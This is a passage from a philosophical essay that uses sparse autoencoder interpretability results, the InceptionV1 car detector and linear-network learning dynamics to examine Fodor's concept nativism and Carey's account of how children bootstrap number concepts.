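Disagreement between SAEs matters more if standard tests can't identify the right dictionary, and in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that they can. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation, which would usually count as a good result. But three found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

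Korznikov and colleagues also trained the SAEs discussed under superposition, whose directions stay close to their random starting values. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. On a test of whether a single latent can identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The random networks discussed earlier also produced readable latents, but in this experiment the network was fully trained and only the dictionary was nearly random.

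The "nearly random" directions could still learn more than that phrase suggests, though. They had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction equal to 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature meets this condition, and its cosine with the new feature is 0.6. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the SAEs did noticeably worse at reconstruction and at editing the model's answers. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

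### Features that are curves

All these methods assume that a feature is a single direction. The positions on circles that networks learn for modular addition don't fit this assumption, and language models have similar structures. For example, Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which GPT-2's activity for the days of the week forms a cycle.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle, which is a simple manifold (a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape). Each latent responded to one arc of the circle, and the arcs were shorter in SAEs with more latents. This happens because shorter arcs reduce the sparsity penalty. With four latents 90° apart, a point halfway between two of them needs both at strength 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41. The worst-case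 penalty is 1.08 with eight latents and 1.01 with 24, so dividing the circle further keeps reducing it a little.

Splitting could use up an SAE's latents. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single curved feature took up most of an SAE's 100 million latents, and the SAE found only three million features. They leave open whether this happens in practice. When they also varied the points' distance from the center, adding latents soon stopped improving the SAEs.

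The arcs are poor candidates for primitives because no arc is more basic than its neighbors, and doubling the number of latents does not show that the network has twice as many primitives. If anything here is primitive, it is probably the position on the circle, a single representation that can take a continuous range of values.

### The same contents from different primitives

Fodor's 1981 argument depends on there being a fact about which concepts are primitive. But different sets of primitives can generate the same contents. Suppose MATCH applies to a card that is both red and circular, or neither. We can define MATCH from RED and CIRCULAR using AND, OR and NOT. We can also define CIRCULAR from RED and MATCH, since a card is circular exactly when it is both red and a match, or neither. CIRCULAR is therefore primitive in one system and compound in the other, even though both systems divide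 cards into the same four types and express the same 16 categories.

Rule and Piantadosi make the point much more generally. Infinitely many simple formal systems can carry out every possible computation, and each has its own primitives. Anything primitive in one system is composite in another. They conclude that if concepts are computations, every concept can be described as having internal structure.

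Fodor's defender can reply that this concerns how one could describe a concept, not how a particular mind builds it. In a language-like medium, there is a fact about how the mind builds it, because the inner sentence for BIG BLACK CAT contains a separate symbol for each part. That is a good reply for a system that uses such symbols, but activation vectors don't come divided into parts. The vector (3, 4) is 3 steps along the first axis plus 4 along the second, and it is equally 5 steps along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

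The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem in the middle of the twentieth century. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colors exchanged. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" to an English speaker, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before that date, and otherwise bleen". Which word is simpler depends on the language one starts from, and the number of latents needed for a blue square likewise depends on the dictionary. Unlike Goodman's example, sparsity does give a way to compare whole dictionaries, but the sparsest dictionary may not match the network's own features, as in the example of the colored shapes.

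W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit", if the linguist adjusts the translation of other words to match. Quine argued that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, with no fact about which was correct. Rival SAE dictionaries resemble these translations, but Quine's translations all fit the evidence perfectly, while SAEs leave reconstruction errors, miss features and depend on accidents of training. Disagreement between dictionaries is therefore not enough to show Quine's kind of indeterminacy.

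### What the disagreement could mean

SAEs may simply be poor tools for finding features. Absorption supports this, because both the probe and the ablations indicated that the model represented the first letter of "short", but the SAE's "starts with S" latent missed it. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data also support it, because the data were built from a known list of features and most of the SAEs failed to find that list. If this is the whole explanation, networks may still have definite primitives.

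A stronger conclusion is that the network has no unique vocabulary. Its activity may have structure that later layers use but that isn't divided into separate items, as with the circle. Subspaces recur even when individual latents do not, which is some evidence for this conclusion, though an unstable tool could also produce that result. Fodor's claim about primitive concepts would be neither true nor false of such a network. He could answer that human thought is different because it has symbols, but then networks would be weaker evidence about whether his claim holds for people.

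The most general conclusion would be that a representation is primitive only relative to a description, in people as well as in networks. There would then be no absolute sense in which most word-sized concepts are primitive, as nativists claim, or in which a learner gains a new primitive, as their opponents claim. SAE experiments can't establish this, because it would be true even if every SAE found the same features. It depends on whether a system's own operations determine a single description that it uses, and Fodor's defender disagrees with Rule and Piantadosi about that.

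### Looking for a preferred description

The most natural way to choose between descriptions is to see what the network does with its activity. Goodman's solution to his puzzle also appealed to use. He held that "green" is better suited to prediction than "grue" because people have used it in so many past predictions. In a network, the nonlinear steps make some directions special. A ReLU acts on one particular weighted sum, so an intervention changes the unit's response only if it moves the activations along the direction those weights define. If every layer only multiplied and added, one could rotate the activation space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and no set of axes would be special.

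However, thousands of units read thousands of overlapping directions, many of which have no clear meaning on their own. Successful edits to a model don't identify a single correct dictionary either. In a test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a researcher encodes the activity for "Paris" and replaces some of the latents' values with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The SAEs with nearly random directions scored 0.73 on this test, and the ordinary ones scored 0.72. The procedure learns which latents to exchange, so it can find a combination that works in many different dictionaries. A more demanding test would be to choose one latent in advance and check whether it has the predicted effect on its own and in new contexts.

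Another possibility is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. One would look for simpler tables of numbers that add up to the network's weight tables, with only a few needed for any given input. Each would be a piece of the network's computation, and since training changes the weights, one could check directly when each piece appeared. These pieces might be better units than the ones SAEs find. But a table can be written as a sum in as many ways as a vector can, so this method would also need a standard of simplicity, and Goodman's problem would arise for that standard.

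Some claims that a representation is new hold under every reasonable description of the features. Whichever pair of axes or number of arcs we use to describe the positions in Nanda and colleagues' addition network, later layers came to use those positions and did not use them at step 0. The evidence that Pythia-6.9B learned to use whether a subject is singular or plural when choosing a verb comes from a probe and from the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on any dictionary. Claims about individual latents are less secure, because another seed might not produce the same latent.

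"Reasonable" has to exclude some descriptions, or no claim would pass. If a dictionary had a separate latent for every input, each new input would be a new primitive, while nothing would be new in a dictionary of arbitrary directions that were already available at step 0. It seems fair to require that a description predict the effects of interventions and count only representations the network uses.

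Even with this restriction, it is easier to show that a representation is new than that it is primitive. A representation is new if the network did not use it before, but it is a new primitive only if no reasonable description builds it from other representations that the network uses. Nobody has checked this second condition for a feature of a large language model. The 1975 version of Fodor's argument is easier to test, because two vocabularies that generate the same contents have the same expressive power, no matter which concepts are called primitive.

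## Layered features and Carey's account of how children get new concepts

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, thinks the way children learn concepts refutes the 1975 version of Fodor's argument. She agrees with nativists that infants have rich innate concepts, including OBJECT, AGENT and CAUSE. But she argues that children later acquire systems of concepts that their earlier ones could not express, by a process she calls bootstrapping. Her main example is how children learn the first few whole numbers. Neural networks also build later features out of earlier ones, so they might seem to be simple models of bootstrapping.

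### From a rhyme to numbers

*Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) begins with two innate systems that deal with quantity. The first tracks individual objects. An infant who sees three crackers go into a bucket holds three symbols in working memory, one per cracker, and can match them one to one against another set. The second represents the rough size of a set with a mental magnitude that grows with the set. Children also gain quantifiers such as "a", "some" and "all" when they start to learn language. They then learn the first numbers in four steps.

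1. Soon after turning two, a child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" and so on while pointing to one object per word. The order is fixed, but the words mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d".
2. Over the next year and a half or so, she learns the first few words one at a time. She links "one" to a stored model of a single object, {i}, and applies the word to any set that matches the model. Some months later she links "two" to {j k}, and then does the same for "three" and "four".
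3. She notices that when she counts a set of three, she stops at the word she already uses for such sets. She starts to align the order of the words with the order of sets that grow by one object.
4. She generalizes from these cases: the next word on the list means one more. "Five" now means exactly five, and likewise for the other words she can recite.

The words in step 1 are placeholders, symbols that get whatever meaning they have from their relations to one another. Carey finds placeholders in science too. Kepler used the term *vis motrix* for whatever in the sun moved the planets, and used analogies with light and magnetism to work out what it might be.

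The stages are well supported. A child who understands only "one" and "two" may recite the numbers to ten but be unable to produce a set of five on request. Carey reports that a child tests at the same stage on very different tasks, and that children who pass one test of the final step pass the others. This is good evidence that something changes at step 4, but it doesn't show what kind of process causes the change.

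### Why "seven" would be new

Carey argues by elimination that a child could not express "exactly seven" before the leap.

| Earlier system | What it represents | Why it cannot express exactly seven |
|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | Three or four individuals at most | It has no symbol for any number, and seven objects exceed its limit |
| Rough magnitude | The approximate size of a set | It cannot reliably separate seven from eight |
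| Quantifiers | Exact values up to three in some languages, and vague amounts | Its exact values stop too early |

Some adults have no count list, including the Pirahã of the Amazon and deaf people who grew up without a conventional sign language. According to Carey, researchers have found no number representations in them beyond these three.

The weak point in Carey's argument is how much logic children start with. The philosopher Gottlob Frege derived arithmetic from logic and the principle that two sets have the same number if their members match one to one. If toddlers have that much logic and can use it to build definitions, they could already express "seven" before they learned it. Carey concedes that nobody knows what logic children start with, and says she would withdraw her claim about expressive power if that logic turned out to be enough. She suspects that innate logic is mostly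 built into how the mind processes information and can't be used to construct definitions.

In 2012 Steven Piantadosi, who later wrote *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* with Joshua Rule, and two colleagues built a computer program that illustrates the alternative. It learns to count as Fodor says a learner must, by combining primitives into hypotheses and testing them. Its 15 primitives include concepts of sets with one, two, three and four members. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, it finds this rule: if the set has one member, answer "one"; otherwise remove a member, apply the rule to the rest, and answer with the next word on the list. For three objects, the rule removes two, gets "one", and moves two words along to "three". The program goes through roughly the same stages as children, although its expressive power never increases.

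Carey replies that before children learn the word, they have no explicit concept of a two-member set to put into such a formula. She also points out that the program learns each word's meaning independently, and that its search would become hopeless if it had to include a child's other concepts. Her best counterexample is Alex, a grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg. Alex learned "one" to "six" as names for set sizes, in a scrambled order, and then as names for the numerals 1 to 6. He also learned names for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 8 is bigger than 7 and 7 bigger than 6. Nobody had shown him sets of seven or eight with their names. The first time he had to label seven objects, he gave the right word, and he later answered 11 of 12 questions correctly when asked to find sets of seven or eight. He can't have confirmed a hypothesis from labeled examples of these sets, because he had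 none. But he was one bird with decades of training, and he had no count list, so he may not have learned as children do.

Elizabeth Spelke, another developmental psychologist, also thinks combination is enough. In her commentary on Carey's book, she suggests that "three" combines two ideas that infants already have, a set of roughly that size and a set built by adding individuals. As evidence, she cites children who, when first taught "four", apply it to five objects more often than to much larger sets. She also doubts that children can use the order of a memorized list. Adults who can sing the American national anthem usually can't say whether "stripes" or "gleaming" comes first without running through the song.

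### Does the leap presuppose what it explains?

Fodor's general argument suggests that step 4 is circular, because a child who concludes that the next word means one more must already be able to think ONE MORE. The philosopher Georges Rey makes this objection to Carey. He argues that to notice that sets of two and three differ by one, a child must already have the successor function, which takes every number to the next. Carey answers that the child only has to take two objects from three, or one from two, and find one left. The object-tracking system can do that, but only for tiny sets, whereas the successor function applies to every number. The child also concludes only that if she adds an object to a set she has counted and counts again, she will stop one word later.

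Rey also argues that expressive power depends on which concepts a mind could ever come to use, not on which ones it can use now. On that view, bootstrapping only makes available what the child already possessed. Carey calls this notion of possession empty, and uses indigo buntings, which migrate by the stars, to illustrate the problem. A nestling learns which way is north by finding the point around which the night sky turns. In a planetarium where the sky turns around a different point, it learns a false north. A vast number of star patterns could come to mean north for the bird, but it has no list of them in its head.

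The inference may also be too weak. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that it fits number systems other than the natural numbers. Suppose a child's number words started again after "twelve", like the hours on a clock. Everything she had observed about "one" to "four" would still fit the rule that the next word means one more. She would need further principles about the list to rule out the cycle, and once she had those, she would no longer need the inference.

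This is a good objection to the claim that step 4 produces the natural numbers, but Carey does not make that claim. She says that the leap gives meaning only to the words on the child's short list, and that children later realize that there is no highest number. The 1975 argument would fail even if the only new concept were SEVEN.

In another commentary on Carey's book, Lance Rips and Susan Hespos ask why the new concepts can't be translated into the old ones. They argue that if bootstrapping is a computable process that turns old concepts into new ones, the process itself should provide a translation. Carey replies that building a new language is different from translating into an existing one. Network training supports her reply. It is a completely specified computation that turns random weights and data into trained weights, but running it does not express the trained network's features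 in terms of anything the random network represented.

Fodor also objected to any theory that makes a concept's meaning depend on its role in thought. If learning that daisies cause hay fever changes the role of DAISY, it seems to change the concept too, so nobody could change their mind about daisies. Carey holds that a concept's reference and some parts of its role together determine its meaning. She doesn't have a complete account of which parts matter, and bootstrapping needs one because placeholders have only a role at first.

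Shea (2011), in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content*, avoids the problem by denying that placeholders have any content. On his account, "one" and {i} become associated because both tend to occur when there is a single object, although neither represented oneness before. Similarly, moving to the next word and adding an object have gone together in three cases:

"one"/{i} → "two"/{i j} → "three"/{i j k} → "four"/{i j k l}

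The child comes to associate the two operations in general, which connects "five" with sets of five. Nothing the child already represents implies this result, so the child does not infer it and needs no premise containing ONE MORE.

Shea's account answers the charge of circularity but doesn't explain how the child generalizes. An association among three pairs does not automatically extend to a fourth. If the child extends it because she grasps what the three pairs have in common, then extending it starts to look like an inference after all. A mechanism that generalizes without representing its own rule would fit his account better, and trained networks contain many such mechanisms.

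### A detector built from parts

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1, an image classifier developed at Google, detects cars. They found a unit that responds to cars and takes input from units in the layer below that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights on these inputs depend on position, so windows raise the unit's activation near the top of its input region and lower it near the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. The unit therefore responds to the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence.

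A simplified version with invented weights might be

car = max(0, 2 × windows above + 3 × body + 2 × wheels below − 3.5).

If each part is present (1) or absent (0), no single part activates the unit. Windows and wheels together give an activation of 0.5, the body and wheels give 1.5, and all three give 3.5.

Olah and colleagues studied a network that had already been trained, so they showed how features for parts feed into the feature for a whole object, but not which formed first. In language models, more complex features have only a weak tendency to form later. In the layer after its car unit, the network Olah and colleagues studied has no separate unit for cars and instead spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs.

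### Broad distinctions before fine ones

In 2019 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out the order in which a simple network learns a hierarchy of categories. Their network is linear, meaning that its units only multiply and add. It has one input unit per item, a hidden layer, and one output unit per property. Take a small data set like theirs:

- A canary grows, moves and flies.
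- A salmon grows, moves and swims.
- An oak grows and has roots and bark.
- A rose grows and has roots and petals.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into patterns, each with a strength *s*. The pattern that all four items share has strength √7 ≈ 2.65. The distinction between animals and plants has strength √3 ≈ 1.73, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have strength 1. Broad distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and properties.

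Let *a* be the strength that the network has given a pattern so far. It is the product of a weight into the hidden layer and a weight out of it. If these start out small and equal, and each pattern starts with its own pair, then in suitable units of time

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

Growth is slow while *a* is tiny, then fast, and stops at *a* = *s*. A pattern that starts at *a*₀ reaches half its final strength at

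*t* = ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1) / (2*s*).

The logarithm varies little, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. With *a*₀ = 0.001, the shared pattern is half learned at time 1.49, animals versus plants at 2.15, and the two fine distinctions at 3.45. The table shows the network's output for "can fly" during training. The correct values are 1 for the canary and 0 for the others.

| Time | Canary | Salmon | Oak |
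|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2.6 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 5.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At 2.6, the network mostly separates animals from plants but hardly separates the two animals, so it gives the salmon a substantial score for flying. Saxe and colleagues compare temporary errors like this one to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

The network learns the patterns in this order only because it has two layers of weights. Without the hidden layer, the equation would be d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, and every pattern that started near zero would be half learned at about *t* = 0.69, whatever the value of *s*. But the hidden layer adds no expressive power, since two linear layers can compute only what one can. The input also gives the canary and the salmon separate units, so they are distinct from the start. The model therefore helps to explain why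 learners acquire some distinctions before others, but not how they could acquire a distinction they had no means of expressing.

### How far the comparison goes

The child in Carey's account starts with concepts, while an image classifier starts with pixel values, random weights and an architecture. The classifier is much closer to the learner the British empiricists imagined, who builds everything from sensations. Carey thinks the empiricist project is hopeless because sensory terms can't express what most words mean, and she knows of no way for a creature without language to get OBJECT or CAUSE from perceptual primitives. The car unit in InceptionV1 counts against her claim about sensory terms if it really represents cars, but not if it represents only a certain visual appearance.

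The classifier's output units are partly like placeholders. There is one for each category, and they exist before training, when they don't yet stand for anything in the network's own processing. Unlike number words, which children learn in order before learning what they mean, the output units have no learned order before they get their meanings. The number symbols in the modular-addition networks are more like a count list, because the network learns a system of relations among them. But the network never connects them to sets of objects, and bootstrapping requires both a structure of symbols and a later mapping from that structure to something else.

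Carey also describes an easier way to get new primitives, in which the primitive's role already exists and the learner only has to find what fills it. For example, a bunting's brain is already set up to treat whatever star pattern it learns as north. An output unit is similar, because the designers chose its role before training. The hidden car detector had no assigned role, so training had to determine both what activates it and how later layers use it. In that respect, it is more like the concepts that come from bootstrapping.

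The child's leap depends on an analogy between two orders, and scientists also use thought experiments and limiting cases. Gradient descent has no separate step for comparing structures, but aligning two orders may not require one. Carey discusses an experiment by Margaret Livingstone and colleagues in which four young macaques learned to choose the larger of two groups of dots and, on other days, the later of two symbols in a list of 21. In both tasks, their choice determined how much juice or water they got. The first time they had to choose between dots and a symbol, they took whichever was worth more. A shared reward was enough for them to align the two orders, and a network trained on two tasks with a shared output might plausibly do something similar.

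The break with earlier concepts is harder to find in these networks. In Carey's strongest cases, the old and new systems are incommensurable, meaning that neither can express the other's central concepts. Young children, for instance, have a single concept of heaviness that combines weight and density. They say that one grain of rice weighs nothing, although they can see that 50 grains weigh something. To separate weight from density, they also have to revise their concepts of matter and volume. Saxe and colleagues' network barely separates canaries from salmon at one stage of training, but only because it is slow to use a distinction already present in its inputs. It has no earlier theory that relies on a merged CANARY-SALMON concept.

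Public language is essential to Carey's account of number, because the count list consists of words that adults teach. In his commentary on her book, Weiskopf argues that bootstrapping in general doesn't require public language. For example, Kepler could have thought that something in the sun moves the planets and introduced a purely mental symbol for it. Weiskopf sees words mainly as signals that a category is worth having a concept for. Human labels play the same role for an image classifier. They indicate which pictures belong together, but not which features, such as wheels, to use in recognizing them.

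### Definition or cause?

When its inputs are all yes or no, the simplified car detector is active exactly when at least two of the three parts are present. It is therefore equivalent to a formula:

(WINDOWS AND BODY) OR (WINDOWS AND WHEELS) OR (BODY AND WHEELS)

Every thresholded sum of yes-or-no features has an equivalent formula of this kind. A follower of Fodor could conclude that the detector is a composite and that training has therefore added no primitive.

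But this conclusion creates a problem for the 1981 argument, which depends on word-sized concepts being primitive. If the formula defines CAR, then one such concept is complex, and people can learn complex concepts according to the 1981 version. If the formula does not define CAR but the unit still represents cars, then training has produced a new primitive. The nativist can avoid both results by saying that the unit represents only a visual pattern.

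The content of Olah and colleagues' car circuit could reasonably be called CAR-LOOK rather than CAR. The child in Laurence and Margolis's example uses DOG for a kind of animal, whatever its members look like, but nothing in the circuit corresponds to "whatever kind of thing this is".

The next question is whether the look is itself composite. The unit outputs a single number, which doesn't show which parts were detected. Windows and wheels give 0.5, but so do wheels and a body detected at two-thirds strength. Thinking BROWN COW requires thinking BROWN, but no particular part is required for this unit to respond. That counts against treating the look as composite, although a nativist could say that the three detectors still determine the content together, through the formula.

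Continued training would be more informative than removing the wheel detector, because removal would change the car unit's responses whether wheels were part of its content or only a cause of its activity. Suppose the network trained further on pictures in which the wheels were always hidden, until the wheel detector's weight fell to zero, while later layers kept using the unit to identify cars. The unit's content has changed if the formula was a definition, but if the part detectors only formed a sustaining mechanism, the unit still represents what it did before and detects it in a new way.

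The two readings also differ on what counts as a mistake. A picture of a shop window above a row of bicycles activates the simplified unit, because it has windows above and wheels below. On the definitional reading this activation is correct, because two of the three parts are present, but on the causal reading it is a mistake, because nothing in the picture looks much like a car. Training supports the causal reading, since it corrects the network for calling the picture a car and not for failing to follow a formula. Under infotel semantics, that would make the parts causes of the representation and not its definition. Someone who takes content directly from the function that the weights compute would disagree.

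Shea's reply to Fodor requires only the causal reading. Greater expressive power is a stronger claim, and the car detector does not support it, because the formula picks out the same pictures. Carey makes this stronger claim about SEVEN, saying that no combination of the child's earlier representations could have picked out sets of exactly seven. Whether she is right depends on how much logic a toddler can use.
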